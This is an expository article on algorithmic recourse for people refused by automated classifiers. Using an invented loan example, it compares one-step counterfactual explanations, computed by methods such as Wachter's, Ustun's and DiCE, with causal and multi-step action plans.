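# Algorithmic Recourse: One-Step Counterfactual Explanations and Multi-Step Action Plans

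## What recourse means for a person turned down by a classifier

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one by changing things within their control. People need it wherever a statistical model decides, or largely decides, who gets a loan, a job interview, an insurance policy or a public benefit. Those turned down often want to know why, and what they could do to get a different answer next time. Research on recourse mostly addresses the second question. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) gave the idea its first formal treatment, defining recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model, which means the institution's rule stays the same while the person changes.

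Most recourse methods give a person turned down by a classifier a counterfactual explanation, a set of feature values close to their own that would have led to acceptance. This is one-step recourse, because it gives only the end state, as if every change happened at once. A smaller body of work produces multi-step recourse, an ordered sequence of actions that leads to acceptance.

### How a score becomes a refusal

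A lender cannot observe in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it infers this from features, the recorded facts that a model uses, such as income or age. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The lender estimates from past data the probability that a person with these features will repay, and approves the loan if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A model that sorts people in this way is a classifier. Setting the threshold means choosing which mistakes to accept, since a low one approves more people who will default and a high one rejects more people who would have repaid. The paper describes this as an ethical decision, and it is hard to see how it could be purely technical.

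Many classifiers add up a score instead of a probability. Take an invented bank that uses three features, with income and debt in units of $10,000 and only whole years counted:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years in the current job

The bank approves anyone who scores 6 or more. One applicant earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has been in her job for a year. Her score is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, so the bank refuses the loan.

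The combinations of income, debt and years in the job that score exactly 6 form the decision boundary between the people the bank approves and those it refuses. The applicant falls three points short of it. She could reach it by cutting her debt to $10,000, earning $55,000, or having four years in the job instead of one, with everything else unchanged in each case. Many mixtures of smaller changes would also work. Under the bank's weights, paying off $10,000 of debt raises the score as much as earning an extra $15,000 a year or spending three more years with one employer.

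These features differ in how much control the applicant has over them. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) sorts features into three kinds. A person can directly change an actionable feature, such as a bank balance. A mutable but non-actionable feature, such as a credit score, changes only as a result of something else, such as regular debt payments. An immutable feature, such as a birthplace, never changes. In the loan example, debt is actionable. Years in the job is mutable but non-actionable, because the applicant can only add years by staying, and the count returns to zero if she leaves. Recourse methods commonly treat income as actionable, though a salary usually changes because of something else a person does, such as changing employer or working longer hours. Some features can change in only one direction. Ustun and colleagues give the example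 of a doctorate, which a person can gain but not lose.

Some applicants can't change features that are labeled actionable. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (2020), Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object that Ustun and colleagues count current debt as actionable. An American with a large student loan at a high interest rate may never manage to pay it down, and bankruptcy will almost never clear it. Opening a savings account, also labeled actionable, may be out of reach for an undocumented immigrant. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would have panels of domain experts and affected people, rather than programmers, decide what counts as actionable. That seems an improvement, but a panel still draws up one list for many applicants, so it does more to make up for programmers' lack of expertise than to help an applicant with unusual circumstances. *From Universal to Individualized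 Actionability* (2026) addresses this problem by setting constraints for each individual.

### Explanation, appeal and objection to the rule

A refused applicant might want recourse or an explanation of the decision, and the two are easy to confuse. Karimi and colleagues distinguish two questions she could ask the bank: what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have led her to develop that profile. Answering the first requires only the classifier, but answering the second also requires knowing how one feature affects another in the world.

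A person can get an accurate explanation for a refusal and still have no way to change the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives an example with 160 past borrowers and two yes-or-no features: whether the person is 60 or older, and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. Among younger borrowers with the savings, 30 of 40 repaid. Among older borrowers, 10 of 40 repaid with the savings and 10 of 30 without. The most accurate model on these data approves only the younger savers, so it refuses everyone aged 60 or older. A lender could truthfully tell a 62-year-old that age was a main reason, and even publish the whole model, but she would still have no route to approval however much she saved. Cheon and colleagues call this "reasons without recourse". Ustun and colleagues point out that a stricter approval threshold can also leave refused people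 with no route to approval, even if the same model gave them one at a looser threshold.

Useful advice can be a poor explanation. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan mainly because of his age. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. Only the second counterfactual gives him something to try, but it hides the feature that weighed most. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, conclude that recourse is a recommendation problem, not an explanation problem. Choosing the most achievable counterfactual for an applicant also means choosing, perhaps unintentionally, which reasons the applicant hears.

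An appeal is different because it depends on the decision having been wrong. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano note that large datasets almost always contain errors. Suppose the loan applicant had already paid off half her debt and the bank's records had missed it. Her true score would be 8 − 3 + 1 = 6, enough for approval. If the bank told her "with $10,000 of debt you would have been approved", she would only need to send in a receipt, whereas an applicant whose records were correct would need to start paying. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore propose that the letter include both instructions: if your profile already matches this description, appeal; otherwise make the changes by a stated date and apply again. They count appeal as part of recourse in a broad sense, while most of the technical literature uses the word only for cases in which the data are correct. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh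 argue, with some justice, that this narrow usage gains moral weight from the everyday meaning of the word, which includes lodging an objection.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish seeking recourse from contesting a decision by what the person believes. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the bank judged her correctly and tries to change both the decision and whether she would repay the loan. Someone contesting a decision believes the bank misjudged her and looks for evidence of the mistake. That evidence may be something the model's features don't include, as when a student accused of cheating produces dated drafts of the essay.

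Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse concerns a future decision and contestation a past one, and that the two need different information. In their example, a model would have hired an applicant, Kenji, if he had had one more year of experience, and would also have hired him if he had been white. He can work on gaining the year of experience. The counterfactual about race is useless as advice, but he needs it to challenge the decision. A method that searches only changeable features will never show it to him. An explanation also does not guarantee a hearing. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes cases in which people receive a legally sufficient explanation but cannot verify it or have no body to appeal to.

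Finally, the applicant might think the rule itself is bad. She might object that debt should not weigh three times as much as a year of steady work, or that 6 is too high a bar. Neither correcting her file nor changing her finances would resolve that complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues set such disputes apart because the decision may be correct by the bank's own principles. Huang and Grote see the issue as justifying the model for everyone it affects, with the burden of proof on the institution. Recourse has little to offer here. As Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, it usually begins after somebody has fixed the target, so contesting the target is a separate task, as is enforcing a legal right to an explanation.

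### Recourse as a standing power

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse matters despite these limits because people need it to plan. Someone who wants a holiday in Hawaii next year might take a training course to get a certificate, use the certificate to get a second job, and save the wages for the fare. Each step makes sense only if she can trust it to lead to the next. Refusals by banks and agencies disrupt such plans. A person may want a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to look after a family, so the refusal damages the whole plan as well as the purchase. She can plan around it only if she knows what would get a different answer.

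A single reversal does not give her that security, because she needs to plan throughout her life and cannot foresee which decision will go against her. This account of recourse draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of "modally robust" goods, which provide a benefit as things are and would still provide it if things were somewhat different. His model is friendship. A friend shows you favour today and would still do so if it became inconvenient, which is why friendship is worth more than any number of favours from a fair-weather acquaintance. On this account, a reversed decision is like a single favour, and recourse is like friendship. An applicant who gets her loan through a lucky tip has had a decision reversed but does not have recourse. Someone whom no bank has ever refused may have full recourse, provided she could get a refusal reversed and knows it.

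Recourse in this sense requires more than the ability to flip the output of a fixed model. If the bank raises its cut-off while the applicant is paying down her debt, the advice she received was correct at the time, but she still lacks recourse.

Pettit's theory is consequentialist, based on judging by outcomes, so Venkatasubramanian and Alfano offer a parallel argument for Kantians. On the Kantian view, human dignity rests on the capacity to choose ends and direct one's own life, and both depend on being able to plan over time.

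Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also consider the objection that many people arguably need security more than they need instructions. Any shock can cost these people a job or a home, and they have the least time and money to follow instructions. A Federal Reserve report on 2015 found that 46% of American adults could not cover a $400 emergency without selling something or borrowing. Offering recourse may also imply that those who fail to use it have only themselves to blame. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that a society can reduce insecurity and improve recourse at the same time. They add that recourse already exists and that the well-off have most of it. For example, the rich pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket, and the well-connected call in a favour to get a job.

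The reply answers the charge of distraction better than the charge of burden. A separate, more modest proposal addresses the burden by setting a ceiling on cost. When even the lowest-cost route exceeds it, the letter should state that recourse is probably not feasible and describe the route without recommending it.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh take the point about blame further. They compare recourse advice to that of a landlord who, after a fire spreads through illegally flammable walls, tells the tenants that less furniture along the walls would have slowed it. They also argue that knowing which possibilities are closed can help people plan, even when it gives them no action to take. That seems right, and it means the argument from planning supports telling people the truth about their prospects, of which actionable advice is only one part.

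### An end state or a sequence of steps

When a route to approval exists, the bank still has to describe it. Suppose it tells the refused applicant that she would qualify with an income of $50,000, her present debt of $20,000 and two years in her current job. Those values do give her a passing score of 10 − 6 + 2 = 6. If her current employer will give her the raise, she only has to wait a year. If she has to change employers to get it, her years in the job reset to zero when she moves, so the result depends on the order of her actions. She reaches 6 by moving now and staying two years, but if she waits a year, moves and applies at once, she scores 10 − 6 + 0 = 4 and the bank refuses her again.

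A sequence of steps, such as taking the better-paid job, staying in it for two years and then applying, would settle this for her. It also resembles the chains of means and ends that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano base their argument on. Working out an end state takes only the bank's formula and her own record, but a sequence also requires knowing which jobs are open to her, what they pay and how long each step takes, and any of that may turn out wrong. The central question about recourse advice is whether a person in her position should get an end state or a sequence of steps. The answer depends on how much more the sequence would help her and how reliably anyone can work it out.

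## One-step counterfactual explanations and how they are computed

Working out an end state means searching the versions of the applicant that the bank would accept for one close to her as she is now. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "close" means. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Martens and Provost. The idea became popular after *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave it a simple formula and tied it to the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR.

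### A loss plus a distance

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until its outputs match past data. Wachter and colleagues freeze the weights and adjust the person's data instead. Write x for the applicant's features, x′ for a candidate counterfactual, f(x′) for the classifier's score on it and y′ for the score she needs. The method looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

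The first term is a loss, the squared difference between the candidate's score and the target score. The second is the distance between the candidate and the real applicant. λ sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance. In practice the program solves for x′ with a low λ, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute change in each feature, divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

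d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of a feature is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. A few extreme earners hardly affect the MAD for income. Dividing by the MAD makes a $10,000 change in income count for less when incomes in the data vary more.

In the invented bank example, the pass mark is 6 and the applicant scores 3. Suppose the MAD among the bank's past applicants is $20,000 for income, $10,000 for debt and two years for time in the job. Her three ways to reach 6 by changing one feature ($15,000 more income, $10,000 less debt or three more years in the job) then have distances of 0.75, 1 and 1.5, so the method recommends the raise. With λ at 0.1, the best candidate is a raise of $8,750, which leaves her 1.25 points short. At λ = 1 it is $14,375, and at λ = 10 it is $14,938, which leaves her about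 a hundredth of a point short.

If incomes varied less, with a MAD of $10,000, the raise would have a distance of 1.5 and the method would recommend paying off debt. Only the spread of other people's incomes would have changed, not the bank's rule or the applicant's finances. This distance is a rough stand-in for effort, and Wachter and colleagues offer it as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject.

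Minimising the sum of absolute changes also tends to concentrate the advice on a few features. With a linear score like the bank's, the whole change goes into whichever feature gains the most points per unit of distance. If the bank instead minimised the plain sum of squared changes, it would tell the applicant that she needs $4,286 more income, $6,429 less debt and 0.21 more years in the job. If she followed this advice, she would score 5.79 and be refused again, because the bank counts only whole years.

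Wachter and colleagues ran into both problems with law school data. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade average and entrance exam score, and then searched for changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search with plain squared distance produced race values of 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search moved two students' grade averages to −1.6 and 8.4, because grade averages span a narrow range and even large changes add little to the distance. With the MAD-weighted distance, only exam scores and, for black students, race changed. One black student would have had an average prediction if he or she had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. Like the counterfactual about Kenji's race, this one is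 evidence that race affected the prediction, not advice the student can follow. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect.

A neural network's score can have many local minima, and a search may stop at one that is not the lowest. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points, keep the best result and suggest using the others as alternatives. The method works well for flipping decisions but less well for keeping advice short. In a test on 60 breast cancer cases, *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) found that it flipped the decision in 59 but changed many features.

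The formula also treats features as independent of one another. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly on the grounds that people can use counterfactuals to find mistakes in their records, and a mistake in one entry need not affect another. They add that an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to the public. Critics including Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, reply that people learn which feature values they need but not how to reach them.

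### The least costly change within an allowed set

Nothing in Wachter and colleagues' formula stops it from recommending a change of race or age. Ustun and colleagues start from what a person is able to change. For a linear classifier, one that adds up weighted features as the bank does, they solve

min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a in A(x)

Here a is a set of changes to the applicant's features, and A(x) contains the changes she can make. Approval is now a requirement, so there is no λ to tune and a solution cannot fall just short of approval.

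Ustun and colleagues turn this into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each changeable feature gets a grid of possible new values, and each value gets a switch that is either 0 or 1. Exactly one switch is on for each feature, including the one for "no change". A table gives the cost of each value, and the changes together must cover the shortfall. For the applicant, twice the rise in income plus three times the fall in debt plus the added years must come to at least 3. The grid can rule out half a credit card or the loss of a doctorate, and extra constraints can forbid changing two linked features together. In their experiments, a commercial solver needed less than a tenth of a second per person.

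The solver either finds the lowest-cost change or proves that none exists, whereas a search like Wachter and colleagues' may fail to find a change that does exist. Suppose the applicant has a year, can pay off at most $5,000 and has no prospect of a raise. She can gain at most 1.5 points from the debt and 1 from the extra year, which is half a point too few. If she could pay off $7,000, she would gain 3.1 points and pass. The proof therefore covers only the allowed changes, and whoever sets the limits on them partly decides whether the solver reports that recourse exists. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, because tight ones can wrongly report that a person has no route. Loose limits also allow absurdly demanding routes, but these have high costs.

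Some methods measure the cost of changing a feature by how far the person moves in percentile rank within the population. One version takes the largest shift in any single feature, so a cost of 0.25 means an applicant must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. Another assigns a higher cost to the same shift near the top of the distribution. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves the share of people above you and costs about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, while moving from the 50th to the 55th costs about 0.11. By default, a percentile of debt counts the same as a percentile of income, although an expert can adjust this.

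To offer alternatives, the program finds the lowest-cost change, excludes that combination of features and solves again. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a flipset. The bank's applicant would get the raise, the repayment and the three years as separate entries, followed by mixtures such as $5,000 less debt with $7,500 more income. In their data, one person refused credit could have got it with a latest payment of $790 instead of nothing, with a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one, or with a payment of $515 and a zero balance in two of those months.

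Their first experiment used records of 30,000 credit card customers to train nine models that differed only in how strongly a penalty pushed them to use fewer features. Accuracy barely changed. With weak penalties everyone had recourse, but stronger penalties left some people without it and raised the median cost for the rest from 0.20 to 0.39. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. Replacing it with a feature for recent defaults would restore recourse. A developer who looked only at accuracy could have deployed a model that left some customers without recourse and not noticed.

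The second experiment, on 150,000 people, compared a model trained on all ages with one trained without anyone under 35. Both were set to approve 10%. For young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A typical 28-year-old had four options under the first model and one under the second. One change listed under the first model was going from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one such payment. The program correctly found the lowest-cost way across the decision boundary, but a lender could not reasonably give that change as advice. A third experiment, on 1,000 German borrowers, found that costs could differ between men and women with similar predicted risk even though the model did not use gender.

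Ustun and colleagues also point out that a flipset leaves out other features that the person might change. For example, the applicant might pay off her debt but change jobs in the same year and lose her point for tenure. The bank could list the features that must stay the same, or recommend slightly more than the minimum change as a buffer.

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) still treats this formulation as standard, but its proofs cover only linear models. For other models, a linear approximation fitted around the applicant may find recourse but cannot prove that none exists. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) avoids this limit by building the set of all points a person can reach and running the classifier on each. This works for any model one can query, though building the sets takes time.

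### Fewer changes, more answers, realistic answers

Later methods mostly add terms or steps to these two formulations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) observes that the great majority still return the closest accepted point and differ mainly in whether closeness means few changed features (sparsity) or a small total distance. Counting changed features during the search makes it much harder, so *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) improves sparsity afterwards. Its method takes a finished counterfactual and restores numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, stopping before the decision flips back.

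The main contribution of the DiCE paper is a method that searches for several counterfactuals at once. Its formula combines the average loss, the average distance from the applicant, and a reward for diversity. The reward is the determinant of a table whose entries are 1 / (1 + the distance between two of the answers). With two answers, it equals 1 minus the square of the entry for that pair. The reward is 0 if the two answers are identical, 0.75 if they are a distance of 1 apart, and about 0.94 at a distance of 3, so it mainly prevents near-duplicates. For the applicant, the reward would be almost 0 if the two answers were raises of $15,000 and $15,100, and much higher if one were a raise and the other a repayment.

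DiCE also replaces the squared loss with a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the score is past the threshold by a margin. With a target probability of 1, a squared loss still penalizes scores that have passed the threshold, so the counterfactual requires more change than the applicant needs. Users can also set limits, such as a ceiling on income, or specify which features may change.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets, covering bail, income and two kinds of credit. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid, meaning the classifier would accept them, even when DiCE generated ten per person. On the bail data, most of the ten counterfactuals from the next best method were duplicates or failures. For numerical features in one of the loan datasets, DiCE's counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse as the alternatives, but they were also further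 from the person's original data. Some were poor advice, such as getting married to earn more than $50,000, which reflects a correlation in 1994 census data.

Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, write that such lists are offered in the hope that at least one answer will suit the recipient. A later section covers experiments on whether people do better with several answers.

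A counterfactual can be close and valid but match no real person, such as a 24-year-old with fifteen years in the same job. Plausibility terms estimate how common each combination of features is in the data and steer the search towards common ones. Realistic counterfactuals tend to be further from the original input. On one set of time series, *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) reports an average distance of 9.87 for a plausibility-seeking method, against 4.06 and 1.50 for two rivals. These figures probably overstate the extra distance that plausibility requires, because the rivals changed the model's prediction in only 36% and 23% of cases, and a failed counterfactual can stay close by changing very little.

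Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible can also make them less varied. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) finds this especially where features are strongly related, because there are then fewer realistic ways for counterfactuals to differ. Even if other people have reached a common combination of feature values, this applicant may not be able to. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) warns that if most of the data come from an ethnic majority, members of minorities may get worse explanations.

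These methods are hard to rank. DiCE's answers were nearly all valid in its own tests, but only a third were valid on the 60 breast cancer cases. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz et al., 2026) attributes such gaps partly to studies using different data splits, models and definitions, and provides a common test bed of 14 methods and 18 datasets. Most methods for individual cases reached perfect validity there, so the choice between them rests on distance, sparsity and plausibility. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou et al., 2026) collects 27 methods and describes similar trade-offs. Solvers like Ustun and colleagues' give guarantees but can become very slow on large models. Gradient searches like Wachter and colleagues' are fast but may produce unrealistic states. Methods that stick to real people's records avoid such states but need enough records nearby. The older methods remain in use. *Algorithmic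 Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026), which extends recourse to models that learn from examples in their prompt, uses DiCE as a standard baseline.

### The case for giving only the end state

A one-step counterfactual explanation fits in a sentence, such as "With $10,000 less debt you would have got the loan," and doesn't require describing how the model works. Wachter and colleagues point out that modern networks can have more than ten million parameters, while people can hold about seven items in working memory, so an explanation of how a network works may be of little use to an applicant even where one is possible.

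Computing a counterfactual explanation also requires no model of the world, which is probably why the great majority of the 50 or more methods that Karimi and colleagues surveyed produce explanations rather than recommendations.

The counterfactual also explains the refusal. Many explanation methods fit a simpler model to the classifier and describe that model instead, so they can be wrong about the classifier. Mothilal and colleagues note that a counterfactual avoids this problem because it reports the classifier's own output. The explanation is true but partial, since a bank can choose a counterfactual that hides the feature that weighed most, as the 65-year-old's refusal showed.

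The remaining argument, that a counterfactual reveals little of the model, holds for a single answer but is much weaker for a list. It matters to lenders worried about trade secrets or about applicants gaming the system. The applicant's three options give her three points on the bank's decision boundary. With three features, three points determine the whole boundary, and she could work out that the weights are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1. Real models have more features and often curved boundaries, so copying one would take many more answers, perhaps pooled from many applicants. Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced attempt to reconstruct the German Schufa credit score, and suggest calculating how many answers a lender could give before its model was at risk.

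### Why advice cannot always be stable

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some classifiers, no method can guarantee similar advice for similar applicants and still point everyone towards recourse. Their theorem covers any explanation that gives each feature one number. This includes counterfactuals, because the difference between the end state and the person's current state gives one number per feature.

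They define two properties. An explanation is robust if the arrow varies continuously with the person's data, so that a tiny change in the data never makes it jump. It is recourse sensitive if following the arrow's direction gets the person what she wants whenever she can get it by moving no further than some limit. This second requirement is weak, because any workable direction will do, the arrow can have any length above zero, and it can point anywhere when the person has no such route.

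Suppose a lender approves firms with a turnover of up to $1 million under a small-business scheme and firms with $5 million or more under a corporate one, and refuses those in between. Any firm can change its turnover by at most $2.5 million. Refused firms below $2.5 million can reach approval only by shrinking, and those above $3.5 million only by growing. If the recommended change varies continuously with turnover, it must therefore be zero somewhere between $2.5 million and $3.5 million, so a firm there gets no direction even though it could reach approval. Recommending the nearest approved turnover avoids the zero, but the advice then changes abruptly at $3 million. A firm at $2.9 million is told to shrink by $1.9 million, and a firm at $3.1 million to grow by $1.9 million.

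The general proof follows the same lines. It assumes that:

- what the person gains depends only on the classifier's outputs before and after the change;
- the goal is neither already met nor out of reach for everyone;
- the permitted changes leave enough room along some straight line to build an example like this one.

The theorem then shows only that there is some continuous classifier for which no method has both properties. The two properties can coexist when the accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted points stays inside it. The invented bank's linear rule has a convex accepted region, and the nearest accepted point moves smoothly as an applicant's data change. Adding a single squared feature can make the two properties conflict, and Fokkema and colleagues expect this conflict in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks.

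Counterfactual explanations always satisfy recourse sensitivity, so they lose stability. The advice can jump at very few points, but every person near one has a close neighbour with very different instructions. This may matter less to someone who follows the advice. The firm at $2.9 million, for example, moves away from the tipping point as soon as it starts to shrink. It matters more to a firm whose turnover drifts for other reasons, or whose records contain a small error.

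Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first where the two conflict. They also suggest giving a set of explanations instead of one. A lender could tell every firm between $2.5 million and $3.5 million about both schemes, so that a small difference in turnover would no longer reverse the advice. Each firm would then have to decide whether shrinking or growing was more realistic.

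## Why a single change often cannot be carried out

The MAD-weighted distance favoured the raise over the refused applicant's two other ways to reach 6 points. The bank would have approved her if her income had been $55,000 instead of $40,000. Suppose she treats this as advice and finds a new job that pays $55,000. Her debt is still $20,000, but her years in the job fall from one to zero. She scores 11 − 6 + 0 = 5, and the bank refuses her again.

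The bank's statement was true. The bank would have approved a person with that income, that debt and one year in the job, but changing employers reset her time in the job to zero. She now needs either to earn $60,000 or to wait a year. If her old employer had given her the raise, $55,000 would have been enough at once, and $50,000 would have been enough after another year there.

Following the advice can even lower a score. A man who earns $20,000, owes $20,000 and has spent five years in his job also scores 3, and he too needs another $15,000 a year. If he changes employers to get it, his years in the job reset to zero and his score drops to 7 − 6 + 0 = 1.

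### What one-step advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, use nearly the same case, plotting an applicant by income and length of employment. A better-paid job raises his income but resets his length of employment, leaving him short of the decision boundary. Waiting for a raise increases both, so he crosses the boundary with a smaller raise than the explanation specified.

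One-step advice assumes that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. Sometimes it does. If a lender tells someone to reduce her lines of credit, she can cancel a card. But if the lender tells her to increase her income, she could ask for a raise, work longer hours or change employers, and the lender doesn't know which she will choose.

The advice also assumes that she can change one feature without affecting the others. A letter that lists only the features to change makes this problem hard to see, a weakness that Ustun and colleagues acknowledge in their own flipsets.

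Barocas and colleagues also object to using the spread of other people's data, such as the MAD, to measure how hard a change is. Two lenders with different records could give the same person different advice, though neither had measured how hard the change would be for him. Barocas and colleagues imagine a man who could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in his job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he may as well wait, unless he needs the loan now. The same change may also be easy for one person and very hard for another.

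A change can also have effects unrelated to the loan. A man who wants a new job for its health insurance gives up that insurance if he stays where he is to build up his length of employment. Higher income helps with much besides credit, so it may be worth pursuing even when it is a larger change by the lender's distance measure.

Finally, one-step advice assumes that the lender's rule is simple and stays fixed. Lenders routinely retrain credit models, which a later section discusses. Even under a fixed rule, an applicant can do worse by going past the recommended change. Barocas and colleagues suggest that a classifier might favour applicants with two to four years in their job and turn down those with five or more. Lenders also set interest rates, so advice that leads to a high-interest loan may not help a borrower who wants a cheap one, and the lender decides which loan the advice describes.

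A lender could avoid some of these mistakes by learning about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because an explanation meant to respect her autonomy would then depend on invading her privacy. Modelling how features affect one another is less intrusive, since much of that modelling concerns people in general.

### From the nearest accepted state to the least costly action

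The methods described so far find the accepted state nearest to the person's present one and treat the difference between the two as the action to take. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues instead search for the least demanding intervention that leads to acceptance once all its consequences have taken effect.

An intervention sets one feature to a chosen value and lets the others change in response. A structural causal model describes that response with one equation per feature, which gives the feature's value as a function of the features that cause it and an unobserved term that stands for everything else about the person. A structural counterfactual is the full set of feature values a particular person would have after the intervention, with her unobserved terms unchanged.

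Their example has two features. A borrower earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000, and hers comes to $200,000. One-step advice would tell her to earn $100,000 or to have a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so that

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

where U is the unobserved term. Karimi and colleagues compute what a higher salary would do in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

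1. Abduction works out U from her record. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, and she has $25,000, so U is $2,500.
2. Action replaces the equation for the feature she acts on with a fixed value, here a salary of $85,000. The equation for the balance stays as it was.
3. Prediction recalculates the rest. Her balance becomes 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, just enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the total because it also adds 30 cents to her savings, so she needs a raise of $10,000 instead of $25,000. In plain distance, a salary of $85,000 with a balance of $28,000 is further from where she started than her present $75,000 salary with a balance of $30,000. But the raise is about half as large a change by Karimi and colleagues' measure, which counts only the changes she makes herself.

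However, the equation leaves out time. If she saves 30% of each year's salary, the extra $3,000 takes about a year to accumulate. If she reapplied the week after her raise, her total would be $210,000 and the lender would refuse her.

Ignoring causes made the advice too demanding here, but it can also make advice too weak. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that wants income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5, so one-step advice tells her to earn another 0.5. If she spends half of anything extra she earns, she needs to earn another 1 instead. If she spends all of the extra, no raise will be enough.

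Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, one-step advice is guaranteed to produce the state it describes only when no other feature depends on the ones the person changes. The person could try to hold the dependent features fixed, but the one-step calculation doesn't count the effort that takes. It may also be impossible. For example, someone who changes employers can't keep a year's tenure.

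Karimi and colleagues compared one-step advice with the lowest-effort intervention on German credit records, modelling gender, age, amount of credit and repayment period with equations fitted by linear regression. One refused customer was a 32-year-old man with $1,938 of credit over 24 months. The nearest profile that would be accepted was the same man at 38. The lowest-effort intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. They estimated that this took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused people, one-step advice required on average 39% more effort than the lowest-effort intervention when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

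The direction of that result was guaranteed, because the causal search can always pick the one-step recommendation if it works and takes the least effort. The experiment measures only the size of the gap, within a causal model that the researchers estimated themselves.

An intervention can change a feature while leaving the effects of its causes in place. If the borrower's family gives her $5,000, her balance rises by that amount and she goes on saving 30% of her salary. Karimi and colleagues call this an additive intervention. Fixing her balance at a set figure would remove that saving from the equations. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* likewise distinguishes savings that a person can raise directly, by selling possessions, from savings that grow only because her income grew.

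The job change still doesn't fit the model. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that finding a better-paid job intervenes on income and length of employment together, and they leave such actions to later work. Making years in the job depend on income would not solve the problem, because a raise from the applicant's current employer doesn't affect her years in the job, while the same raise from a new employer resets them to zero. The model has to include "change employer" as an action, with its effect on each feature.

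### When nobody knows the causal model

This method requires the true causal model, meaning both the graph (which features cause which) and the equations. Karimi and colleagues concede that people rarely have it. Majumdar and Valera (2024) write in *CARMA* that experts can often draw the graph, but that knowing the exact form of the equations is generally impossible.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that when a person's action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, no matter how much data they have or what kind. An example from Plečko and colleagues, recast here as a training course and a test score, shows why. People who skip the course score 0 on average and people who take it score 1, with the same bell-shaped spread in both groups, and the lender accepts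 a score of 1 or more. In one world consistent with these scores, the course adds 1 point to everybody's score. In another, it also reverses everybody's position relative to the average, so someone who would be half a point above average without the course ends up half a point below average with it.

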